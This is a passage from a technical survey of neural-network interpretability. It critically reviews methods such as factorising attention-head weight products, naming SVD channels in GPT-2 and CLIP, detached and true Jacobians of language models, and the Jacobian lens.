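With a transformer, COMiX reached 74.3% on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos network and 78.9% for the conventional one. On an insertion test, which adds pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the prediction recovers, it scored 0.74, against 0.49 for the best alternative. On the corresponding deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.121, against 0.110 for the best alternative. Sivaprasad and colleagues took the other methods' results from an earlier paper, so differences between the networks may explain some of the gap. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that how methods rank on deletion tests depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels.

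Another limitation is that a map of pixels shows where the evidence is but not what the network recognises there. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network. The autoencoder rewrites the features as a combination of a few concepts from a large learned set, and the rest of the network receives only that combination. Each class score is then an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. For one picture of a school bus, a concept that responds to yellow contributed 4.3% of the score. The network learns the concepts without labels, so names such as "yellow" and "wheel" are people's interpretations of the pictures that activate them.

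## Attention heads: factorising weight products without data

Every nonlinear network discussed so far, including B-cos networks, needs a new matrix for each input. But each attention head in a transformer applies two weight matrices one after the other with nothing nonlinear between them, so their product is the same for every input. Anyone with the weights can compute and factorise this product without running the model.

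### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens and predicts the next one. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that position. Each block then reads the stream and adds its output to it. A block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which works on each position separately. At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at each position into one score per token in the vocabulary. The final vector therefore holds the penultimate features, and the row of $W_U$ for token $c$ is the class direction $w_c$.

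Because every layer adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs. The main complication is normalisation, which rescales the input to each layer and to the unembedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) omits normalisation and biases. Apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

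An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. At position $i$, a head gives each position $j$ up to $i$ an attention weight $a_{ij}$. These weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then adds

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

to the residual stream, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$. The value matrix $W_V$ compresses $x_j$ into a short vector, and the output matrix $W_O$ expands it to full length again.

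The attention weights depend on the input through a softmax of the products $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two further weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one that records the attention weights and a second that reuses them, so that each head is linear in the second run. This resembles the frozen map of a ReLU network, except that the input determines only how much of $W_OW_Vx_j$ reaches position $i$. The product $W_OW_V$ describes what a head moves when it attends to a position, but not when it attends there.

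### Only the product matters

The short vector between the two matrices limits the rank of their product. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, the residual stream has 768 coordinates and each head has a width of 64, so the product has at most 64 channels.

Like the coordinates of the penultimate features, those of the short vector are arbitrary, because for any invertible matrix $M$,

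$$(W_OM^{-1})(MW_V)=W_OW_V .$$

Factorising $W_V$ or $W_O$ alone gives results that depend on $M$, while factorising the product does not.

The product maps the residual stream to itself, and the stream's coordinates are also partly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's behaviour the same. Rotations don't change singular values either. Without normalisation, stretching the stream would also leave the model's behaviour the same, but it would change the singular values of every head. Normalisation removes most of this freedom because it divides by the vector's length, which stretching changes.

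### From input token to output score

The simplest transformer has no layers, and its scores are $W_UW_Ex$, where $x$ has a 1 for the current token and zeros elsewhere. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one attention layer, without an MLP, adds one term for each head $h$:

$$y_i=W_UW_E\,x_i+\sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\;W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E\,x_j .$$

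Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ stand for the tokens themselves. The long product has one column for each token the head might attend to and one row for each token the model might predict. Its row for token $c$ is a class explanation, restricted to what passes through that head. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most the head's width.

Elhage and colleagues searched these matrices for large entries and found combinations of three tokens. For example, a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind". The formula also predicts a type of mistake, because the attention weight depends on both the earlier token and the current one, while the effect on the scores depends only on the earlier token. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such errors were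 common in the expanded weights.

In deeper models, this product covers only one of many routes. Later heads take the outputs of earlier heads as part of their input, which changes both the information they move and the positions they attend to. MLPs add routes that no constant matrix describes. The product $W_OW_V$ remains exact, but $x_j$ now combines everything earlier layers have added.

### A test for copying

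Many heads seem to copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own score. Elhage and colleagues use eigenvalues to detect this automatically. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue of the token-to-score matrix means that attending to some combination of tokens raises the scores of that combination. For example, attending to a plural noun might raise the scores of plural nouns and lower those of singular nouns.

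The matrix is enormous, but it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $W_VW_EW_UW_O$, which is only as wide as the head. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely and many are complex numbers. In a trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggested copying, as did the largest entries in their matrices.

Elhage and colleagues call this strong evidence but not proof. A two-token vocabulary shows what can go wrong. Let the columns be the attended tokens and the rows the predicted ones:

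$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but attending to token 1 lowers token 1's score by 1 and raises token 2's by 3, so this head favours token 2 whichever token it attends to. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average across tokens.

The test's result can also change when the model's probabilities don't. A head whose matrix is the 2×2 identity copies perfectly and has eigenvalues 1 and 1. Subtracting 2 from every entry changes both scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but the eigenvalues become 1 and −3. Subtracting each column's average before computing the eigenvalues, as with the explanations in the three-input network, makes the two matrices identical.

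### Reading a channel as a list of tokens

Copying is only one thing a head can do. For a fuller description, researchers decompose the product into channels, $W_OW_V=\sum_k s_ku_kv_k^\top$. With $z=\sum_ja_{ij}x_j$ for the attention-weighted average that the head reads, its direct contribution to the score of token $c$ is

$$\sum_k s_k\,(v_k\cdot z)\,(w_c\cdot u_k).$$

Only the activation $v_k\cdot z$ depends on the input. The overlaps $w_c\cdot u_k$ come from the weights, and sorting them ranks the tokens that channel $k$ promotes. A negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom of the ranking, which are as informative as those at the top because the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ can flip together.

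*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the table, each output is the channel's strength multiplied by its average activation, and layer and head numbers start at 0.

| Head and channel | Strength | Top tokens | Output for "he" sentences | Output for "she" sentences |
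|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 9, first | 9.15 | her, she, herself | −2.5 | 6.0 |
| Layer 10, head 9, second | 7.87 | her, she, herself | −1.9 | 4.0 |
| Layer 9, head 7, second | 8.87 | his, he, himself | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Layer 11, head 7, first | 22.07 | herself, her, hers | 16.7 | 17.1 |

Head 9 in layer 10 behaves as its lists suggest. Its first two channels push towards feminine words when the sentence is about a woman and away from them when it is about a man. The channel in layer 11 has a similar list and more than twice the strength, but it pushes towards feminine words in both cases, and the amount differs by only 0.4, compared with 8.5 for the first channel in layer 10. A list can therefore correctly describe what a channel writes without showing whether the channel helps to choose the pronoun.

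The list also assumes that what the head writes reaches the unembedding unchanged. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this assumption on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They added a direction to the residual stream and compared the change in token scores with the list for that direction. In the last layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for MLP directions and 0.75 for attention directions. It was between 0.33 and 0.49 for attention in the preceding seven layers, and close to zero for MLPs in the first six layers. Token lists are therefore a fair guide to what the final layer does but a poor guide to what early layers do, since later layers still transform the early layers' output.

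An MLP's two weight matrices can't be multiplied into one as a head's can, because the MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}f(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where the nonlinear function $f$ acts on each hidden unit separately. One can still decompose each matrix on its own and read the side of each piece that lies in the residual stream as tokens. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* builds an explanation method on such rank-one pieces of MLP weights, with no extra training. But each piece of $W_{\text{in}}$ generally spreads over many hidden units, and $f$ then mixes the pieces together. No matrix $M$ can be inserted between the two matrices without changing the function, so the hidden units' own coordinates matter.

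### Masking and swapping channels

Experiments that alter a channel can test whether the model relies on it. Ahmad and colleagues decomposed the matrices of every head and MLP in GPT-2 Small and gave each channel a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks, with the weights fixed, to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few channels as possible. In the MLPs and the value–output products, a masked channel receives the value it would have had on an altered prompt with a different answer, rather than zero.

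| Task | Channels kept | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name who receives something | 9% | 0.77 | 0.70 and 0.79 |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 3% | 0.86 | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Complete a later year | 5% | 0.33 | not reported |

In the first task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The low match for years is less serious than it looks because many later years are correct, but it's hard to tell how much less serious without an accuracy figure. The trained masks preserved the predictions much better than keeping the strongest channels or a random selection. They almost entirely removed the strong feminine channel in layer 11.

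For the pronouns, Ahmad and colleagues also replaced each gender channel's activation with its average from sentences about the other gender, and amplified the channels, twentyfold in one set of tests. On sentences about men, "he" scored about 2.5 higher than "she" before this swap and about 42 lower after it. The reverse swap had a similar effect, and at high amplification nearly all the predictions flipped.

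The change went in the direction predicted from the lists, which is better evidence than the lists alone. But the shift was many times larger than the original gap, so it shows that these channels *can* control the pronoun without showing that they decide it at their normal strength. Ahmad and colleagues leave the channels' exact causal role open, and they tested only one small model.

They have less support for some of their other labels. In the matrix that sets the attention scores of head 6 in layer 9, they describe the seventh channel as separating people from actions because it averages 3.52 on names and −4.44 on words such as "gave", but this is a correlation on one kind of sentence. The strongest channel in the same matrix mostly responds to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

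### Naming the channels of CLIP

Image models have no vocabulary that can be used to interpret a channel, but CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so text can be used instead. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decompose the value–output products in the last four layers of a CLIP image transformer into 4,096 channels in total. They map each channel's output direction into the shared space and describe it as a sum of the embeddings of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of concepts.

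The five phrases nearest to a direction form a coherent list but often cover only part of its meaning. A direction for red apples might be described only as "apple". Choosing phrases to reconstruct the direction as closely as possible covers more of the meaning but produces odd mixtures. The SITH method picks phrases one at a time, scoring each by how well it matches the part of the direction still unexplained and how similar it is to the phrases already chosen. It described one channel with "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", and another with "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos".

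A language model rated these lists for coherence, which tests whether they sound sensible. A stronger test replaced the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions, which hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on several image datasets. The most informative test used the names to choose an edit in advance. For Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, a language model picked out the channels whose phrases described backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set those channels' strengths to zero.

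| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random channels | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Channels named as background | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the names matter. But removing whole heads already gave most of the gain, so splitting the heads into channels added only 2.6 points for the worst group.

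Other edits worked less well. Removing channels named as sexual or violent, so that CLIP would retrieve safe content for unsafe queries, raised the success rate from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A model trained for this purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%. Strengthening the channels relevant to a task raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets. A channel's name can be accurate even if the channel isn't the main place where the model handles that concept.

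SITH's factorisation needs no data, which is why Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, but its naming step subtracts the average embedding of a large image collection, CC12M, to align images and text. That step also needs the list of phrases, and it can only name a channel with a phrase from that list.

### Features need not be perpendicular

The SVD makes all the written directions perpendicular, and all the read directions too. Nothing obliges a model to arrange its features this way. Suppose a head reads two features from perpendicular directions and writes them along $p=(1,0)$ and $q=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which point in fairly similar directions, as "fire" and "heat" might. The product is

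$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its channels have strengths of 1.26 and 0.63. The stronger one writes along $p+q$ and the weaker along $p-q$, and neither is a feature. The stronger channel's list would mix fire with heat, and the weaker channel's list would seem to oppose them. Deleting either channel would damage both features. A head may also handle more features than it has channels, and then no set of channels can match them one to one.

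If two channels are equally strong, rotating the pair gives another valid decomposition, so their individual directions are arbitrary. If their strengths are close but not equal, small errors in the weights or the arithmetic can mix their directions. The documentation for TransformerLens's *SVDInterpreter*, which computes these vectors, warns that results can differ between devices for numerical reasons.

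The two channels of head 9 in layer 10 may be a real case of splitting. They write along perpendicular directions but have almost the same list, and their activations rise and fall together between the two kinds of sentence. The simplest reading is that one distinction is split across both channels. If so, editing only one of them would have a weaker effect than expected from its list.

Manvi and Tajreen relax the requirement by cutting each weight matrix into blocks of columns and decomposing each block separately, so directions from different blocks don't have to be perpendicular. To compare methods, they ran Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and measured the share of each layer's actual output that lay along a typical direction, minus the share along a random one. For the attention output in layer 6, the difference was 0.346 with blocks and 0.097 with the whole matrix. For an MLP in the same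 layer, it was 0.107 with blocks and 0.016 with the whole matrix.

These figures favour the blocks less than they seem to. By default the attention comparison uses eight directions, and the shares of eight perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so their average is at most 0.125. The whole matrix's average is close to that limit. An average of 0.346 is possible only if the block directions overlap heavily, so that the average counts the same output several times. A fairer test would measure how much of the output each set reconstructs. Manvi and Tajreen do this for the blocks, but compare them only with random directions.

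They also decompose $W_O$ alone, so the result depends on the arbitrary matrix $M$ inside each head. The blocks passed all 182 of their evaluations, but the criteria were lenient. In the steering test, for instance, a correlation of 0.05 was enough to pass, and the first six layers were exempt.

### Strong channels and busy channels

A strong channel can contribute less than a weaker one when the input lines up poorly with its input direction, as happened in the network for rotated squares. Averaged over real text, the squared size of channel $k$'s output is

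$$s_k^2\;v_k^\top C\,v_k ,$$

where $C$ is the average of $zz^\top$. The head's weights do not determine $C$, just as a filter alone does not determine its pattern.

Weak channels can hold learned information too. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those expected of random matrices. The trained matrices differed from the random prediction at both the smallest and largest singular values. At both ends, the singular vectors overlapped considerably with the main directions in which the models' activations vary. Dropping the smallest singular values as noise could therefore remove learned information.

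Decomposing $W_OW_VC^{1/2}$ instead of $W_OW_V$ orders the channels by their actual output. However, computing $C$ requires running the model on a collection of text, and different text can give different channels. This ordering would still keep the feminine channel of layer 11 near the top for the pronoun sentences, because that channel is both strong and constantly active. Finding the channels that determine whether the model predicts "he" or "she" requires comparing the two kinds of sentence.

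## Language models: an exact matrix for one prompt

The weight products inside an attention head are the same for every prompt, but a whole language model has no such constant matrix, because its attention weights, MLPs and normalisation all depend on the input. For any one prompt, each of these takes a definite value, and fixing those values leaves a chain of matrices, much as fixing the active units does in a ReLU network. James Golden works this out in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, whose final version appeared in October 2025.

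### Three things to hold fixed

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $r(x)$. Fixing $r$ at $r^*$, its value on the prompt, reduces normalisation to multiplying the vector by the constant $1/r^*$.

The MLPs use activation functions such as

$$\text{Swish}(x)=x\,\sigma(x),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The factor $\sigma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, so it works like the on–off switch of a ReLU with settings in between. Fixing $\sigma$ and leaving $x$ free makes the function linear. Llama's MLPs contain another product as well. They compute

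$$W_{\text{out}}\big(\text{Swish}(W_gx)\odot W_ux\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $\text{Swish}(W_gx)$ is a gate that scales each entry of $W_ux$. With the whole gate fixed at its value $g^*$, the MLP becomes the matrix $W_{\text{out}}\operatorname{diag}(g^*)W_u$.

The attention weights also keep their values, as in the two imagined runs that Elhage and colleagues describe, so each head adds up fixed multiples of $W_OW_Vx_j$.

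Everything else in these models is linear, and their linear layers have no biases, so the matrices account for the whole output. To multiply them out, Golden marks the fixed factors as constants in the software that computes derivatives, which programmers call detaching, and differentiates the final feature vector with respect to the prompt's embeddings. The output stays the same. The result, the detached Jacobian, has one matrix $J_i$ for each token of the prompt:

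$$h=\sum_i J_i\,x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $h$ is the vector of penultimate features at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token. The score of a candidate token $c$ is $w_c^\top h$, which is exactly the sum of the contributions $(J_i^\top w_c)^\top x_i$ from each token of the prompt.

An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 coordinates, so each $J_i$ has 9.4 million entries, and an eight-token prompt requires 75 million in total. Computing them takes about ten seconds on one graphics processor. For longer prompts, an approximate method finds only the strongest channels. In Gemma 3 4B, it found the top 16 for prompts of up to 100 tokens.

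### The frozen slope and the true derivative

A single Swish unit shows how this matrix differs from an ordinary Jacobian. The frozen slope is $\sigma(x)$. The true derivative has a second term, because $\sigma$ also changes when $x$ does:

$$\text{Swish}'(x)=\sigma(x)+x\,\sigma(x)\big(1-\sigma(x)\big).$$

| | $x=2$ | $x=-2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| Frozen slope | 0.88 | 0.12 |
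| Frozen slope times $x$ | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| True derivative | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| True derivative times $x$ | 2.18 | 0.18 |

Unlike the derivative, the frozen slope reproduces the output when multiplied by $x$. But the derivative correctly predicts the effect of small changes. Raising $x$ slightly from −2 lowers the output, while the frozen slope predicts a rise. The frozen slope correctly predicts the effect of one large change, setting $x$ to zero.

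The frozen maps reproduce the output of whole models almost perfectly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports relative errors below $10^{-13}$ in double precision for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. An earlier version covered models up to Llama 3.3 70B, with errors near $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. Errors of this size come from rounding. Multiplying the embeddings by the ordinary Jacobian gives a vector far from the output.

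### "The bridge out of Marin is the"

Golden's main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" (Marin is a county north of San Francisco), which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". The input directions of the model's strongest channels lie close to the embeddings of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and of some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. When the output directions are read through the unembedding matrix, they give plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

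Qwen 3 14B continues the same prompt with "only". For three of its layers, the table shows the first few words for the strongest channel of the matrix computed up to that layer's output.

| Layer | Matrix for "The" | Matrix for "bridge" | Matrix for "out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | largest, most, first | bridge, bridges, gateway | hardest, ones, exit |
| 28 | bridge, longest, largest | bridge, bridges | highway, exit, bottleneck |
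| 33 | only, first, last | bridge, bridges, only | only, last, first |

The lists look sensible, but the column for "The" oddly includes "bridge". The embedding of "The" is the same in every sentence, so it contains nothing about bridges. "Bridge" must come from the fixed gates and attention weights, which the rest of the prompt helped to set. Other words therefore partly determine the contribution of "The" to the score of "only". This could matter a lot, since the first token's matrix has the largest singular values in all the models that Golden compares.

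The lists are unintelligible in earlier layers, and the paper describes the change as something like a phase transition. Part of the change may come from the reading method, since Manvi and Tajreen found that such lists are a poor guide to what early layers do.

Golden also compares Llama 3.2 3B with Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. The strongest channel often contains common function words, such as "the", "a" and "what" after "To see" in both models. The next channels are more specific. After "Will break", Llama's second channel includes "confidentiality" and "independence", while Qwen's includes "ties", "neck" and some Chinese words. The published version interprets this as a sign that Llama represents abstract English meanings more deeply, but by its own count the contrast is strong for only 14 of the 100 phrases. Qwen's non-English words, which appear for 38 phrases, are a clearer difference.

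### Nearly rank one

The matrices have very few strong channels. For the first token, the average stable rank over the 100 phrases was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, where the first token is a marker for the beginning of the text. A stable rank of 1.06 means that the squares of all the singular values except the largest add up to 6% of the largest value's square. Later tokens had somewhat higher stable ranks. The stable rank of the product of the layers' maps falls steadily with depth, although the maps of individual layers have many more strong channels near the end of the network.

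The paper concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation. But the predicted word may still depend on the others, as the choice between the classes did in the three-input network. The strongest channel for "To see" raises "the", "a" and "what" together, so the choice among them could easily depend on weaker channels. One could determine this for any given prompt by deleting the weak channels and checking whether the predicted word changes.

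### What exactness leaves open

An error of $10^{-13}$ sounds like strong evidence that the matrix describes the computation. But for a prompt with a single token $x$ and output $h$, the matrix

$$\frac{h\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

also maps $x$ exactly to $h$, because $x^\top x=\|x\|^2$. It has rank one, and anyone who knows the input and the output can write it down without looking inside the network. On a longer prompt, giving each token the matrix $h\,x_i^\top/\sum_j\|x_j\|^2$ works just as well.

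With one input number, matching the output exactly determines the slope, since only 0.88 turns 2 into 1.76, but with more inputs it determines very little about the matrix. For a one-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, it puts 3,072 conditions on 9.4 million entries, so countless other matrices would reproduce the same output. A tiny reconstruction error does confirm that the software held the right factors fixed and left nothing out.

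The justification for this particular matrix therefore depends on what we choose to hold fixed, and more than one choice is reasonable. For example, a small gated layer with the outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ should give 6 and 8 at the input $(2,3,4)$.

| Held fixed | Rows of the matrix | Matrix times input | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) | 6 and 8 | 2 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | (3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) | 6 and 8 | 1 |
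| Average of the two | (1.5, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) | 6 and 8 | 1.14 |
| Nothing (true Jacobian) | (3, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2) | 12 and 16 | 1.14 |

Three of these matrices are exact, but they divide credit for the outputs differently among the inputs. The input $x_1$ gets no credit when it is held fixed, and all the credit when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are held fixed instead.

In an online comment about his method, Golden argues that it gives the exact dimensionality of a representation because the map has no higher-order terms. However, the exact matrices for the small gated layer also differ in stable rank, with values of 2, 1 and 1.14. Each value is correct for its matrix, but none is the dimensionality of the layer.

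Fixing the attention weights has a similar drawback. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", suppose a head copies "Mary" because the second "John" directs the head's attention away from the first "John". The frozen map credits "Mary" with what the head copied but gives the second "John" no credit for directing the attention.

### Testing the choice against interventions

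Tests that change the network can support one choice over another. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) fixes the same three kinds of factor as Golden but treats gated products differently, using the average in the table above, which it calls the half rule. This rule gives half the true Jacobian of the product, so each factor gets equal credit.

Jafari and colleagues use activation patching as their benchmark. It replaces the activation of one component with its value from another prompt and measures how the output changes. This is slow because every component needs its own run. The usual shortcut multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output. Jafari and colleagues used the frozen gradient instead. They took 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped, and measured the effect on the difference between the two names' scores.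 For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.006 with the ordinary gradient and 0.956 with the frozen gradient.

GPT-2's MLPs have no gated products, so the half rule doesn't affect that result. The result supports fixing the normalisation, the activation factor and the attention weights, which both methods do. Swapping the names probably changes the activations too much for a derivative to be accurate, and the Swish example shows that the frozen slope can do better on large changes. The frozen gradient also beat the ordinary one on Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which do have gates. But Jafari and colleagues didn't compare the half rule with Golden's choice of fixing the whole gate, so the best treatment of gates is still unknown. A correlation also can't show whether the estimates are all too large or too small by the same factor.

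*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same rules as this version, including the half rule, to look for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task.

### Away from the prompt

A ReLU network's frozen map holds throughout a region around the input, but a Swish gate changes continuously, so any change to the embeddings also changes the frozen map. Golden first called language models "locally linear", but the published version uses the more accurate "pointwise linear". *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* warns that the matrix can be extremely different a short distance away. It also argues that this matters less for language models, because real prompts contain only the embeddings of actual tokens, not the points between them.

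That defence is fair if the matrix is only meant to describe one prompt, but the matrix doesn't show what would happen if the prompt said "Oakland" instead of "Marin". Replacing the word changes the embedding, the gates and the attention weights, while the frozen map keeps the gates and attention weights fixed. The true Jacobian may not predict the result accurately either, because it is a local approximation and swapping a word is a large change.

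The paper's own interventions are three steering examples. Golden computes the matrices for the phrase "The Golden Gate" up to a layer in the second half of the model and applies them to the embeddings of a new prompt. The layer's activation is then mixed with the result:

$$\lambda f(x_{\text{new}})+(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{steer}}\,x_{\text{new}} .$$

Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B, asked about a trip to Arizona, put the bridge in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". The paper describes these as pilot results, but also says they confirm that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations.

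That conclusion is too strong. The rank-one matrix built from the same phrase would turn any new prompt into a multiple of the activation that "The Golden Gate" produced, and adding a fixed vector like this to a layer is already a standard way to steer a model. A detached Jacobian with one dominant channel does nearly the same thing, since nearly all its outputs point in one direction. To show that the rest of the matrix matters, the experiment would need to show that the Jacobian steers better than a plain steering vector of the same size. Golden has also attributed the success of steering to the exactness of the matrices, but they are exact only for "The Golden Gate", and steering applies them to a different prompt.

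### True Jacobians also narrow

True Jacobians give a partial check on the low rank, because computing them doesn't require choosing what to hold fixed. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed them for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. Multiplying the layers' Jacobians shows how a small change at an early layer affects the end of the residual stream.

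They measure the width of this product with an effective rank based on entropy. Let $p_i$ be the share of the squared singular value $s_i^2$ in the sum of all the squares. Then

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad \text{stable rank}=\frac{1}{\max_i p_i}.$$

The stable rank depends only on the strongest channel's share of the total, while the effective rank also depends on how widely the rest is spread. If one channel has half the total and fifty others have 1% each, the stable rank is 2 and the effective rank is 14. The participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, is 3.9, but Fernando and Guitchounts use this measure only for single layers.

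In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of 4,096 dimensions. In Gemma it fell to 5.9 over 42 layers. Training causes most of this drop. OLMo's effective rank was about 326 with random starting weights and about 42 after training, measured over all its layers.

Fernando and Guitchounts compare their results with a stable rank of roughly 1 to 3 for the detached maps of Llama 3.2 3B. The two figures are compatible, because the stable rank of a matrix can never exceed its effective rank. But neither precisely confirms the other, because the studies used different models, matrices and measures. In both studies, the number of strong channels falls as more layers are multiplied together.

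"True" and "frozen" also differ less here than the names suggest. Fernando and Guitchounts compute each Jacobian by passing the activation of a sample's last token through one block with no other tokens present. An attention head with only one position to attend to always gives it a weight of 1. These Jacobians therefore include how the normalisation and the gates respond to a small change, but not how the attention weights respond, and they leave out everything that moves between positions.

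Eigenvalues would not reveal the narrowing. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 1, which might suggest that it treats two directions equally, but its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. The large entry feeds the second coordinate into the first. Fernando and Guitchounts separated each layer's Jacobian into a part that sets the eigenvalues and a part that feeds directions into one another in this way. Removing the second part from every layer of Llama raised the effective rank of the product from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the effective rank to 2.5. They edited the matrices and not the model, so this explains where the narrowing comes from without showing what it does to the predictions.

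A Jacobian can't establish an upper limit on how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output, although Fernando and Guitchounts also treat the bottleneck as one. The Jacobian measures only the response to small changes. An output can depend on an input even where the slope is zero, as with the ReLU function that levels off at 1. Two different words can likewise lead to very different outputs even if the model barely responds to small changes in either word's embedding.

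Both kinds of matrix have to be recomputed for each new prompt, and an average over prompts is not a safe substitute. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed true Jacobians from a middle layer to the last in four language models, on text ranging from news to Python code. The singular values of the average matrix were unlike those of the individual matrices.

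## The Jacobian lens: one average matrix from a middle layer to the output

An average of many Jacobians can be useful even though it may resemble none of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic average a language model's Jacobians from a middle layer to the output, and use the result to turn intermediate activations into lists of words. They tested this method, the Jacobian lens, mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

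Unlike a frozen map, the lens uses the same matrix at a given layer for every prompt, and it isn't exact for any prompt. The evidence for it therefore comes mainly from experiments that change the activations.

### Turning an activation into words

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token position $t$. A small change to this vector also changes the final vector $h_{L,t'}$ at the same position and at later ones, and a Jacobian describes each of these effects. The lens averages them:

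$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages that resemble the text models train on, each 128 tokens long. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation $h$ by $J_\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. These are the words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from the middle layers include "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

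Each token $c$ has a lens vector

$$v_c=J_\ell^\top w_c ,$$

which is the class-explanation formula with $J_\ell$ in place of $A$ and a middle layer in place of the input. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) folds the final normalisation into $w_c$, apart from a scale factor that all the tokens share, so the ranking of the tokens depends only on the dot products $v_c\cdot h$.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unintelligible. The lens vectors there also vary mostly within a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, while deeper in the network they spread out over most of the stream. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell whether the early layers lack content that could be put into words or the lens fails to detect it.

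### The logit lens and the tuned lens

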